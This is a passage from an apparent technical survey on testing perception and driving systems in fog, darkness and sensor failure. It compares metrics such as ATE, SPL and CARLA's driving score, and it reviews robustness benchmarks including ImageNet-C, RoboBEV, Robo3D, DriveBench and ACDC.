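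When systems' accuracy in the hard condition rises linearly with their accuracy on ordinary data, ranking them by ordinary accuracy gives nearly the right order for the hard condition. Testers still need hard data to measure the size of the drop, because a system that scores 95% on ordinary data could score 90% or 60% in the hard condition.

But accuracy on shifted data doesn't always follow this line. On slides of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy for familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% for a new one. The line also accounted for only 44% of the variation when plain random noise was added to photographs. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%, as their simplified model had predicted. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together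 with features irrelevant to the answer can even reverse the slope, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Accuracy on small photographs with added fog follows the line closely, but that is weak evidence that a car's cameras will behave the same way in real fog.

A model may also be above the line simply because it has trained on the hard condition, as CLIP had on drawings.

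### Position, path and arrival

A navigation system estimates its position many times a second, and testers can compare the estimated route with the true one. The usual measure is absolute trajectory error (ATE). The tester first shifts and rotates the estimated route to fit the true route as closely as possible, since the software picks its own starting point and axes. Then, if d is the distance between the estimated and true positions at each moment:

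ATE = square root of the average of d²

Absolute trajectory error (ATE) is the root mean square of the position errors, so large errors get extra weight. Errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2 metres have a plain average of about 0.6 metres but an ATE of 1 metre. Shifting and rotating the estimated path to fit the true one before scoring can hide a fault, because a robot that always places itself three metres too far left will score zero error.

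Absolute trajectory error (ATE) covers only the moments when the software gave a position. One robot might track its position through all 500 metres of a smoky tunnel with an ATE of 1.5 metres, while a second gets lost after 60 metres and reports nothing more, with an ATE of 0.1 metres. By ATE alone, the second robot is 15 times better. Testers therefore also need the completion rate, which is the share of the route for which the software gave a position. It is 100% for the first robot and 12% for the second.

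For a robot that has to reach a goal, the simplest score is the success rate, the share of runs in which it stops close enough to the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives three metres as the typical limit. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) proposed taking the length of the path into account too, with a measure called success weighted by path length (SPL):

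SPL = average over all runs of S × L ÷ (the larger of P and L)

S is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the length of the route the robot took. In the paper, 0.5 was expected to be a good score in reasonably complex places that were new to the robot.

Two robots can both score 0.5 on success weighted by path length (SPL) and still perform very differently. *SmallPlan* (2025) gives the example of a robot that succeeds in half its runs by the shortest route, and one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. If the task is finding people in a smoke-filled building, the robot that always arrives is plainly better, so evaluations should report the success rate alongside SPL.

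SPL also depends on how far away the goals are. A two-metre detour reduces the score to 0.67 if the shortest route is four metres, but only to 0.95 if it is 40 metres. For this reason, *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against using SPL to compare datasets with very different route lengths. A tester who finds a lower SPL at a foggy site than at a clear one should therefore check that the routes at both were about the same length.

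*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that pausing and turning on the spot do not lower a robot's SPL score. This is a flaw in most tests, but it may be an advantage in smoke, where it is sensible to stop and look around.

Another measure, the oracle success rate, counts a run as successful if the robot came close enough to the goal at any point, even if it then kept going. According to the survey, if this rate is much higher than the ordinary success rate, the robot has trouble learning when to stop. The comparison is useful in hard conditions because a robot that can't recognise a door through smoke may go straight past it.

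### Penalties for bad driving

A car can reach its destination and still have driven terribly. CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, combines both aspects in a driving score. Under the rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for each route is:

driving score = (percentage of route completed) ÷ (1 + total penalty points)

The score for each route is the percentage completed divided by 1 plus the sum of the penalties. The penalty is 1 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 ÷ (1 + 0.7 + 0.4), or about 38. The final score is the average over all routes.

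Any such formula weighs quite different kinds of harm against each other. A car scores 50 if it finishes the route but hits a pedestrian, if it finishes after running four stop signs without hitting anyone, or if it drives perfectly for half the route and then halts. Testers should publish the number of collisions separately, since readers can't work it out from the score.

The rules can also heavily penalize cautious driving. The leaderboard compares a car's speed with that of nearby traffic at the end of each quarter of the route and adds a penalty of up to 0.4 points if the car is too slow. A car that incurs the maximum every time finishes with a score of 100 ÷ 2.6, or 38, which is worse than driving at normal speed and hitting a pedestrian. If the simulated traffic doesn't slow down in fog, a car that rightly slows to match the visibility may lose points.

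### Weighting by how often conditions occur

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy across corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. But their metric, mean corruption error (mCE), weights all 15 corruption types equally. The weight given to each kind of condition therefore depends on which corruptions the tester includes. If a suite has three kinds of blur and one kind of fog, blur counts three times as much as fog.

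Suppose A and B are going into a car, and 70% of its hard driving is in darkness, 25% in rain and 5% in fog. Using the error rates for each condition from the earlier table:

- A: 0.70 × 50 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 70 = 53.5%
- B: 0.70 × 75 + 0.25 × 45 + 0.05 × 30 = 65.3%

With equal weights, B led by 10 points. When each condition is weighted by how often the car meets it, A leads by almost 12, because B's main advantage is in fog, which is rare. If the rest of the hard driving is split equally between rain and fog, A has the lower error rate once darkness makes up more than about 52% of the total.

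Including easy driving in the score can reverse the ranking again. In clear daylight, B errs on 10% of inputs and A on 30%, so B makes fewer mistakes over the whole year if more than about 37% of driving is in those conditions. An operator choosing one system for all driving should then pick B, though A is the better choice for a night service.

The right weight for each condition depends on how often the car will meet it, which varies with where and when the car drives. It also depends on how much damage a mistake could do, since a mistake on a fast road is likely to do more damage than one in a car park. If testers publish the results for each condition, operators can apply their own weights.

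### The worst condition

An average can hide a condition in which the system is useless. In RoboBEV, one detector kept 49% of its clean score on average but only 13% in the dark. Scoring each system by its worst condition exposes this. A's worst error rate is 70%, in fog, and B's is 75%, in darkness, so A wins narrowly. The developer of a car that is supposed to handle every condition on a list should care about this score, since a car that fails in one of them doesn't meet the claim however well it does in the others. (WildDash, the collection of driving scenes built around visual hazards, reports the effect of each hazard separately.)

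A worst-condition score depends on which conditions are tested, because adding a condition can only worsen the score or leave it unchanged. It also depends on chance. If a system errs on exactly half of all inputs in each of 20 conditions, and each condition is tested with 50 pictures, the worst of the 20 measured error rates will typically be about 63%. A tester who finds an alarming worst condition should therefore retest that condition on new data before trusting the result.

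### How many test cases are enough

Hard conditions are rare, so hard test sets are often small. With 100 corrupted pictures, B's error rate of 50% has a margin of about 10 points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each system gets its own 100 pictures, the 10-point gap between A and B has a margin of about 14 points, so we can't tell from this test which is better. Reducing the margin to the size of the gap would take roughly 190 pictures per system. Giving both systems the same pictures and comparing their results picture by picture usually reduces the number needed.

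If a car brakes correctly in all 100 runs on a foggy track, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because a car with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 runs. Safety tests often look for failures much rarer than that.

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent, but successive video frames show nearly the same scene. Ten thousand frames from ten foggy drives may provide little more information than ten observations if the fog, road and traffic hardly change during each drive. Miller and colleagues created similar repetition with photographs by building test sets from a few originals and several altered copies of each. The models' results on shifted data were considerably more scattered when the test set was repetitive in this way than when the training set was.

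Scores in driving simulations also vary between runs. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, submitted identical driving systems to CARLA's leaderboard more than once and got scores more than one point apart, so a half-point lead on that leaderboard meant very little. The variation was large relative to the best score under the rules of the time, which *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) puts at 6.8 out of 100.

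### Credit for stopping

Under all the accuracy scores above, a system that declines to answer when visibility is too poor, as in thick fog, gets the same mark as one that answers wrongly, although declining may be much safer.

One remedy is to report both coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and the error rate on those answers. Suppose B gets a monitor that makes it decline 60 of 100 corrupted pictures, 46 of which it would have got wrong. It gets 4 of the other 40 wrong, so its error rate falls from 50% to 10%, at 40% coverage. The error rate alone would be easy to game, because a system could answer only the easiest picture and make no errors.

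A tester can instead combine everything into one score, say 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%. B scores −150 if it answers everything and +20 with its monitor. But a system that declines every picture scores 0 and beats B without the monitor, even though it is useless. If declining loses half a point, the useless system drops to −50 and B with its monitor drops to −10. The penalty for declining should depend on what happens next. It should be small if a radar can take over, but large if the car has to stop in a motorway lane. The tester should also run the same monitor on clean inputs, since a car that stops in light drizzle would do well in a test containing only storms.

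The earlier CARLA rules unintentionally gave credit for stopping, which entrants could exploit. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* also multiplied route completion by a penalty factor, but each infraction shrank that factor by a fixed proportion. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), which used the leaderboard's scoring, gives the factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. Two vehicle collisions, for example, left 36% of the score (0.6 × 0.6).

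On a long route, a car could score higher by stopping early, because route completion grew steadily with distance while penalties compounded. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that each kilometre multiplied their car's penalty factor by 0.43. Driving two kilometres instead of one therefore doubled route completion but lowered the score, multiplying it by 2 × 0.43, or 0.86. If I is the factor per kilometre, the score is highest when the car stops after −1 ÷ ln(I) kilometres, however long the route is. For this car that was about 1.2 kilometres, on routes averaging more than ten.

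The researchers made the same car stop early on purpose. Its average route completion fell from 69% to 11%, but its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. No good entry on the leaderboard completed more than about 18% of its routes, and the researchers concluded that all of them were stopping early, deliberately or not. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a car that crashes and gets stuck also has low route completion.

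The CARLA team later acknowledged that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish, and introduced the present formula in March 2025. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the new score always rises with distance, so stopping early no longer helps. Stopping can still give a higher score if the hard part comes at the end. For example, a car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50, while one that finishes the route but hits two pedestrians scores 33. Stopping is also the right thing to do in that case, but the score is the same whether the car stopped because it couldn't see or because its software froze.

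A tester can tell these apart by deciding before the test on which runs the car should stop safely instead of finishing. Stopping safely counts as success on those runs and as failure on all the others, so a car that always stops or never stops will fail some of them. Zendel and colleagues use negative cases, in which a system should fail in a defined way, for single images. This scoring method extends the idea to whole drives.

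## Experiments that corrupt existing images and sensor data

The easiest way to make a hard test case is to degrade existing data. A researcher applies a degradation of known type and strength to labelled images or lidar scans, keeps the labels, and runs the same trained system on the original and degraded versions. The two versions differ only in the degradation, so any drop in the score should come from it.

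The labels must still be right after the data is corrupted, and making sure of this sometimes takes thought. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for lidar, simulates dark cars by deleting some of the laser points that landed on vehicles, since black paint reflects little laser light. It keeps each car's box in the labels because a real black car would still be there. Researchers also have to avoid changing anything else by accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the pictures in ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has a little compression damage.

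The clean score must also depend on the sensor data, and in some tests of language models for driving it did not.

### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C set the pattern for these experiments. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and wrote algorithms to apply 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Most imitate a particular cause, such as bit errors (impulse noise), ice on a lens (frost) or a camera moving quickly towards an object (zoom blur). Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Where possible, the algorithms also vary the damage within a level, so that the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture.

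Researchers may train on almost anything except these corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, such as spatter on the lens.

ResNet-50, a much better network than the reference model AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, meaning it made about a quarter fewer mistakes on damaged pictures. Its relative score, which counts only the rise in errors, was 105.0, meaning damage raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Nearly all of the improvement came from ResNet-50 being a better classifier in general. The improvement was also uneven, with 43% fewer errors than AlexNet on brightened pictures but only 11% fewer on those seen through frosted glass.

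Some other designs did improve on both measures. ResNeXt-50 scored 68.2, with a relative score of 88.6, and the larger ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2 and 80.1. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones, so a developer choosing between those two by clean accuracy would have picked the worse one for bad conditions.

Scores on this scale are hard to interpret for networks trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Li and colleagues found that such images already include similar noise, blur and weather, so a low error may come from training on these kinds of corruption, which the ban was meant to prevent.

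Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested much smaller changes, using sequences in which a picture alters slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed, the network ResNet-18 gave a different answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time. In a car, this instability would make the boxes around detected objects flicker on and off.

### Corrupting a whole car's sensors

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduces 27 corruptions, each with five severity levels, for the cameras and lidar on a moving car. The corruptions cover weather, sensor noise, motion, the shapes and materials of objects, and alignment between sensors. For example, the software imitates a bump that knocks the sensors out of line by adding random errors to the numbers that relate the camera's position to the lidar's.

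In one motion corruption that did a lot of damage, Dong and colleagues added small errors to the estimate of the car's own motion. Software uses this estimate to correct each lidar scan for the car's movement. The lidar on the cars that recorded nuScenes, a widely used collection of city drives, takes a twentieth of a second per scan. At 50 km/h the car travels about 70 centimetres in that time, so points from the start and end of an uncorrected scan don't line up.

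Both Dong and colleagues and the Robo3D team simulate fog in lidar scans with a physical model of the laser pulse. An echo from an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−2αd) of its clear-air strength, where α describes how fast fog weakens light and the 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice. If fog weakens laser and visible light equally, then at 50 metres of visibility, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 9% of their contrast in a camera image, while the laser echo keeps about 0.8% of its strength. This doesn't make lidar worse than a camera in fog, because lidar supplies its own light and can register weak echoes. The fog itself also reflects some of the pulse. When that reflection is stronger than the object's echo, the simulation moves the object's point to a place in the fog where there is no object.

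The table gives some results on nuScenes as average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | All corruptions | Snow | Camera noise | Faulty motion correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | cameras | 41.7 | 22.8 | 5.7 | 15.0 | n/a |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 49.8 | 55.9 | n/a | 11.0 |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.2 | 57.0 | 52.7 | 55.0 | 31.9 |
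| TransFusion | both | 66.4 | 58.7 | 63.3 | 64.5 | 9.0 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 64.4 | 27.6 |

Errors in motion correction harmed every detector here that used lidar far more than snow did. Such errors are easy to leave out of a list of hard conditions. But the designers chose how large to make the errors, so the ranking depends partly on their settings.

The snow results also depend on the dataset. The score of PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, fell from 78 to 36 in synthetic snow on KITTI's street scenes but barely changed on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues think the rainy drives in nuScenes had prepared the detectors. Kong and colleagues noticed a similar difference in Robo3D and suspect the scanner, because nuScenes scans contain fewer points and detectors trained on them may handle patchy data better. The scoring rules could also matter, since KITTI counts a car as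 found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, while nuScenes checks only how close the centres are. Retraining on nuScenes without the rainy drives would test the first explanation.

### What a second sensor adds

Dong and colleagues conclude that combining cameras and lidar makes a detector more robust. The averages in the table seem to support this, since the detectors with both sensors lost about 11% of their clean scores, while the lidar-only CenterPoint lost 16% and the camera-only BEVFormer lost 45%.

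Combined detectors look better in this comparison than they should, though, because many of the corruptions damage only one sensor and leave the other working perfectly. When snow affected both sensors in the KITTI scenes, the combined detector Focals Conv's score fell from 86 to 35, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN's fell from 84 to 52.

A detector that combines cameras and lidar can also depend too heavily on one of them. RoboBEV covers 30 camera-only models and three that use both sensors. Xie and colleagues took a version of BEVFusion trained with both and removed data from one sensor at a time. Its nuScenes Detection Score was 0.71 with both sensors working, 0.68 when every image was black, and 0.33 when only the lidar points in the quarter-circle ahead of the car were kept. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scored higher than that, at 0.41. With no lidar points, the combined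 detectors scored zero.

Adding a second sensor can make a perception system perform worse if that sensor's data is bad. In synthetic darkness, BEVFusion using cameras and a working lidar scored 0.679, slightly less than the 0.693 of a version that used only lidar.

In *MSC-Bench*, Hao, Liu and colleagues tested six detectors and four systems that map lanes and kerbs from sensor data. They used 16 corruptions, six of which affect the cameras and lidar at the same time. In one, several cameras fail while the lidar loses some of its laser beams.

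One can roughly check whether such failures compound each other. CMT, the most robust detector, kept 72% of its clean score when cameras failed and 65% when laser beams did. If the two losses were independent, it should keep about 47% with both, and it kept 48%. All six detectors did at least as well as this calculation predicts. All four map systems did worse. GeMap kept 46% and 89% in the separate tests, which predicts 41%, but it kept only 32%. So even a complete set of single-failure tests would have been too optimistic about the map systems. (Among the corruptions that weren't pairs, synthetic snow hurt the map systems most, leaving them with 20 to 24% of their clean scores.)

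Some of these numbers are hard to believe. BEVFusion kept 30.25% of its clean score when laser beams were missing and exactly the same share when cameras failed too, although camera failure alone cut it to 64%. Hao and colleagues don't explain this.

MSC-Bench's results also conflict sharply with RoboBEV's. Both suites removed two, four or five of the six cameras from the nuScenes recordings and averaged the results. BEVFusion kept 98% of its clean score in RoboBEV and 64% in MSC-Bench, even though its clean scores were almost identical. In RoboBEV it kept 95% with all the images black, so losing some cameras in MSC-Bench apparently lowered its score far more than losing every camera in RoboBEV. Perhaps the two groups' software represents a missing camera differently. Until someone finds the cause, neither figure is a safe estimate of how a camera failure would affect a car.

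### Designs that held up

Dong and colleagues and the RoboBEV team both found that a detector's score on clean data is usually the best predictor of its score on corrupted data. The clean score is less useful for predicting what percentage of that score the detector keeps under corruption, which also depends on the detector's design.

Camera-only detectors have to work out how far away things are. Some first estimate a distance for every pixel and use it to place what they detect on a view from above. Others skip that step and look up image features for candidate objects directly. In RoboBEV, the detectors that skipped it generally kept a larger share of the score they had on uncorrupted images. DETR3D kept 71%, while four versions of BEVDet, which estimates distance first, kept 46 to 56%. Xie and colleagues found that a related detector's distance estimates had the largest errors in snow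 and darkness, where its scores also fell most. Distance errors are a plausible cause of the lower scores, because a wrong distance early on puts the whole object in the wrong place.

Pre-training a network on a related task before the main one also helped. One BEVDet version kept 29% of its clean score in darkness without pre-training and 37% with it, although the pre-trained version did worse in fog. Ordinary pre-training did not help when cameras were missing, but pre-training a network to fill in hidden parts of its input did, raising another detector's score from 0.23 to 0.28.

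Memory can also help a system cope with missing frames, because earlier frames may show what the missing ones would have shown. SOLOFusion has versions that use a short history, a long history, or both. When frames were missing at random, the short-history version kept 56% of its score on clean data, the long-history version kept 51%, and the combined version kept 64%. A longer history alone evidently wasn't enough, since that version did worst.

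Kong and colleagues compared lidar systems that sort points into small cubes called voxels with systems that flatten them into a 2D picture. On one set of street scans, the flattening systems made more errors under almost every corruption. The researchers think voxels help by evening out small shifts in the points' positions.

Their own results complicate this. When another car's lidar interfered, GFNet, which uses flattened pictures, made twice as many errors as the reference system on those scans. On nuScenes, with the same interference, it made fewer than half as many errors as the reference, and it had the best overall score of the 12 systems tested. GFNet may suit the nuScenes scans better, or the reference may have done unusually badly on them, but the ratio of their errors can't show which.

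The evidence against fast, lightweight designs is more consistent. PointPillars had the worst mean corruption error of the lidar detectors on all three sets of recordings in Robo3D. Dong and colleagues found that on KITTI, PointPillars and another detector built for efficiency lost larger shares of their clean scores than the other lidar-only detectors. This is a problem for carmakers, whose software has to run in real time on limited hardware.

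### Good answers without a picture

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and some researchers want to use them to drive cars or explain driving decisions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these models on DriveBench, which has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The researchers corrupted the images in 15 ways, including adding the effects of rain, water on the lens and video compression.

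Most of the models seemed barely affected by the corruption. On questions about what was in the scene, graded by another language model, GPT-4o averaged 35.4 points on clean images and 35.3 on corrupted ones, while people dropped from 47.7 to 38.3. Taken at face value, these scores mean that fog and darkness affected GPT-4o less than they affected people.

The researchers then replaced the images with black ones. This table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions such as whether a particular car was going ahead, turning left or turning right.

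| | Clean image | No image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, small | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, large | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, large | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o answered as well without the images as with them. The questions contained clues, because they identified each car by the camera that recorded it and its position in the image. A car near the centre of the front camera's view is probably going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time and got half the questions right, even after the researchers had rebalanced the data. In the original dataset, "going ahead" was the correct answer to about 79% of the questions about the test car's own next move.

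GPT-4o's small drop under corruption therefore doesn't measure its robustness on these questions, because fog can't remove information the model wasn't using. An easy way to check for this is to run every corruption test once with no image and subtract that score from the clean one. By this measure, 36.5 points of the large Qwen2-VL's score depend on the picture, and none of GPT-4o's do.

The grading also hid the problem. On questions about the car's own motion, GPT-4o scored 45 points with clean images and 50 when it had no images and made up its answers.

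Many of the models could recognise image corruption when the question mentioned it, for example by asking about important objects on a snowy day. Such questions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 points for snow and 13 for darkness. Some models began to reply that they couldn't tell from the image. That answer is better than a guess, but the test marks it as wrong, so tuning a model to this score would train it to guess.

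Newer models may well use the picture more than these do, but a high score on such questions wouldn't show that unless someone also tested the models without the picture.

### How realistic the damage is

The fog in ImageNet-C comes from an algorithm that generates random cloud patterns. It doesn't thicken with distance, so a person five metres away and a building a hundred metres away get the same amount of fog. These images wouldn't count as foggy under Zendel and colleagues' checklist.

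The driving suites take similar shortcuts. RoboBEV simulates night by darkening daytime images, without adding light from headlights or street lamps. It sets fog strength by "thickness" and "smoothness", which can't be converted into metres of visibility. MSC-Bench does better, defining its fog levels as 300, 150 and 50 metres of visibility and its snowfall in millimetres per hour.

Tests that corrupt data from several sensors are harder because the simulated conditions have to match across sensors. Dong and colleagues used physical models of weather for the lidar scans but ordinary image effects for the cameras, so the simulated fog may differ between the two sensors. Hao and colleagues derived the camera fog from the lidar settings to avoid this problem.

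Dong and colleagues respond that recordings made in real bad weather are scarce and usually come from different cities, cars and sensors than the training data, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the weather. They accept that synthetic weather differs from real weather, but report that detectors performed consistently on the two.

In one of two checks of RoboBEV's realism, Xie and colleagues compared how often each pixel brightness occurs in images of synthetic and real bad conditions, and found similar patterns. This is weak evidence, because two images can match on this measure and still affect a detector very differently. In their own results, motion blur barely changed the pattern of brightness but caused large drops in performance.

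In the other, more convincing check, they trained a detector on daytime images and tested it on real night drives, where its score fell from 0.387 to 0.085. Adding the synthetic corruptions to its training raised the night score to 0.125. The corruptions therefore have something in common with real darkness, or at least training on them helps a detector cope with it. But they didn't compare these corruptions with an unrelated kind, which might have helped as much, and the improved night score was still only about a third of the original daytime score.

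### Practising for the test

Developers routinely alter their training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them, so that a network learns from more varied examples. This is called augmentation. If the alterations resemble the corruptions in the test, the network has already been trained on similar corruptions, even if its developer never looked at the test images.

The rules of ImageNet-C forbid training on the test's distortions but allow training on others, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise and the Gaussian noise in the test both add a random amount to each pixel and differ only in how those amounts are distributed. A developer could therefore follow the rules and still give a model most of the benefit of training on the test noise.

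Xie and colleagues retrained five detectors on the RoboBEV test suite's own corruptions. BEVFormer's score doubled in synthetic snow, from 0.19 to 0.38, and rose from 0.27 to 0.40 under motion blur, while its clean score stayed at 0.52. Averaged over all eight corruptions, it kept 74% of its clean score, up from 60% before retraining. A reader who saw only the 74% could easily attribute it to the network's design rather than to the retraining.

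With cameras missing, BEVFormer improved only from 0.32 to 0.33, even though its training had included missing cameras. DETR3D got slightly worse at handling missing frames. Training can teach a network to recognise a car through snow, but it can't restore a missing image. Xie and colleagues conclude that coping with missing input needs a different design, and that models being compared on RoboBEV should not be trained on these corruptions.

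The same objection applies to the repair method proposed alongside DriveBench. A vision-language model identifies how an image is corrupted and picks a program to clean it before it goes to the detector. On six of RoboBEV's corruptions, this raised BEVFormer's score from 0.31 to 0.35. But the researchers had trained a separate cleaning program for each corruption, so the result doesn't show how well the method would handle a corruption outside those six.

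In Robo3D, Kong and colleagues tried to avoid overlap between the training and test corruptions. They deleted laser points at random during training, reasoning that nobody can predict the pattern of data corruption on a real road, and also varied the voxel size. Together these steps lowered the reference system's mean corruption error from 100 to 96.1. But several Robo3D corruptions also delete points, so the training probably still overlapped somewhat with the test.

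Mixing pieces of separate street scenes into one scan helped more, lowering the error from 100 to 86.0 and also making the system more accurate on clean data. Because this mixing doesn't imitate any corruption in the suite, the result is better evidence of general robustness. Such gains aren't universal, since Dong and colleagues found that several augmentations hardly helped on their own suite.

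Competitions put more pressure on teams to practise for the test. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with 140 teams and nearly a thousand entries. Its five tracks covered detecting objects with cameras alone, detecting them with cameras and lidar, mapping the road, predicting which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, and estimating distance. The organisers used 18 camera corruptions and three lidar failures. Successful teams combined sensors and trained networks to reconstruct missing data. They also altered their training images, in some cases by simulating environmental conditions, as the organisers had done to make the test. Part of any gain from that technique may therefore come from practising for the test.

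The later RoboSense competition also tested changes that an image filter can't produce, such as a switch from one kind of vehicle or robot to another. Teams can prepare for these too, but they need recordings from the other machine. Organisers of a contest built on corruptions can also make preparation somewhat harder by keeping a few corruption types secret until the final scoring and reporting the results on those types separately.

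## Data recorded in real hard conditions

Researchers can take sensors to places with real fog or other hard conditions, record and label the data, and replay it to the system under test. Because the weather is real rather than modeled, its effects on cameras, lidar and radar are physically correct and consistent with each other. The recordings also contain things that few people would think to simulate, such as headlights reflecting off a wet road.

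Researchers who record data in real hard conditions have little control over them. They cannot set the visibility in fog to 50 metres, and a foggy drive differs from a clear one in its streets, traffic and light as well. They may also have to wait a long time for fog. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that thick fog occurs during 0.01% of typical driving in North America.

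### When fog raises the score

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. They labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 metres) and 4,000 in snow or rain. The bad-weather frames were too few for training, so they trained detectors only on clear-weather frames and tested them on roads elsewhere.

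The table gives average precision for cars that are moderately difficult to detect. The combined systems use a camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which sends out infrared flashes and records only light returning from a chosen range of distances.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
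| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four, combined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All four, adaptive | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Dense fog cut the lidar detector's score by more than half, because the droplets reflect the laser pulses. The camera detector did slightly better in dense fog than in clear weather. Bijelic and colleagues attribute the radar's improvement in fog to simpler scenes, where fewer vehicles on the road, or larger gaps between them, leave fewer cars hidden behind others. Fog surely doesn't help a camera, so the same effect probably hides some damage to the camera's score, though how much can't be determined from the recordings.

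A fog chamber gives researchers more control than a road does. Bijelic and colleagues also recorded scenes in one, with visibility set to 30, 40 or 50 metres and lighting for day or night. The same scenes are available without fog, so a change in results can't be due to different traffic. But a chamber holds only a few vehicles and people, so its scenes vary much less than those on a road.

The road recordings support a finding from synthetic tests that a system can perform worse with a good sensor and a damaged one than with the good one alone. In dense fog, the system that combined its sensors at the end scored almost ten points lower than the camera alone. The adaptive system avoided this. The networks that process its sensors' data exchange information early on. The system also measures how much the readings vary within each small patch of each sensor's data, and gives less weight to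 patches that fog has made uniform. During training, the researchers also switched off sensors at random.

The patch measure helped in clear weather as well as in fog, though. Without it, the same design scored 80.3 in clear weather and 77.3 in dense fog, so the measure added about five points in clear weather and four in fog.

### Recording the same street twice

Driving the same route again on a clear day is one way to separate the effects of weather from everything else. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) did this in Switzerland for *ACDC*. They recorded fog, night, rain and snow, one condition at a time, and kept only the parts where the condition was intense. They also recorded a clear daytime drive along the same route for each of these drives. Software then matched the two GPS sequences as a whole, which handles loops in the route better than picking the nearest point.

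A network might, for example, score 80% on its usual clear-weather test set, 65% on the clear Swiss images and 45% on the matching foggy ones. We would blame fog for all 35 lost points if we didn't have the clear Swiss images, which show that 15 came from the new streets and camera, and 20 from the fog and whatever else changed between the two drives.

Parked cars and pedestrians move between paired recordings, and the researchers mounted the camera outside the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Part of any difference between a rainy image and its clear partner may therefore come from the windscreen. All 4,006 labelled images in the 2021 release show hard conditions, so calculating the drop in performance on matched streets requires labels for the clear images as well.

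The published experiments still give a good idea of how much the weather matters. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a segmentation network, DeepLabv3+, on one kind of image at a time. The clear images came from Cityscapes, which was recorded on other drives in central Europe. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and label agree divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged.

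| Tested on | Trained on clear images (Cityscapes) | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Training on rain raised the night score from 25% to 46%, even though the rain images contain no night driving. This is most likely because the network got used to this camera and these roads, although rain and darkness may also share effects such as low contrast. Either way, the whole gap between the 25% night score and a typical clear-weather score cannot be attributed to darkness.

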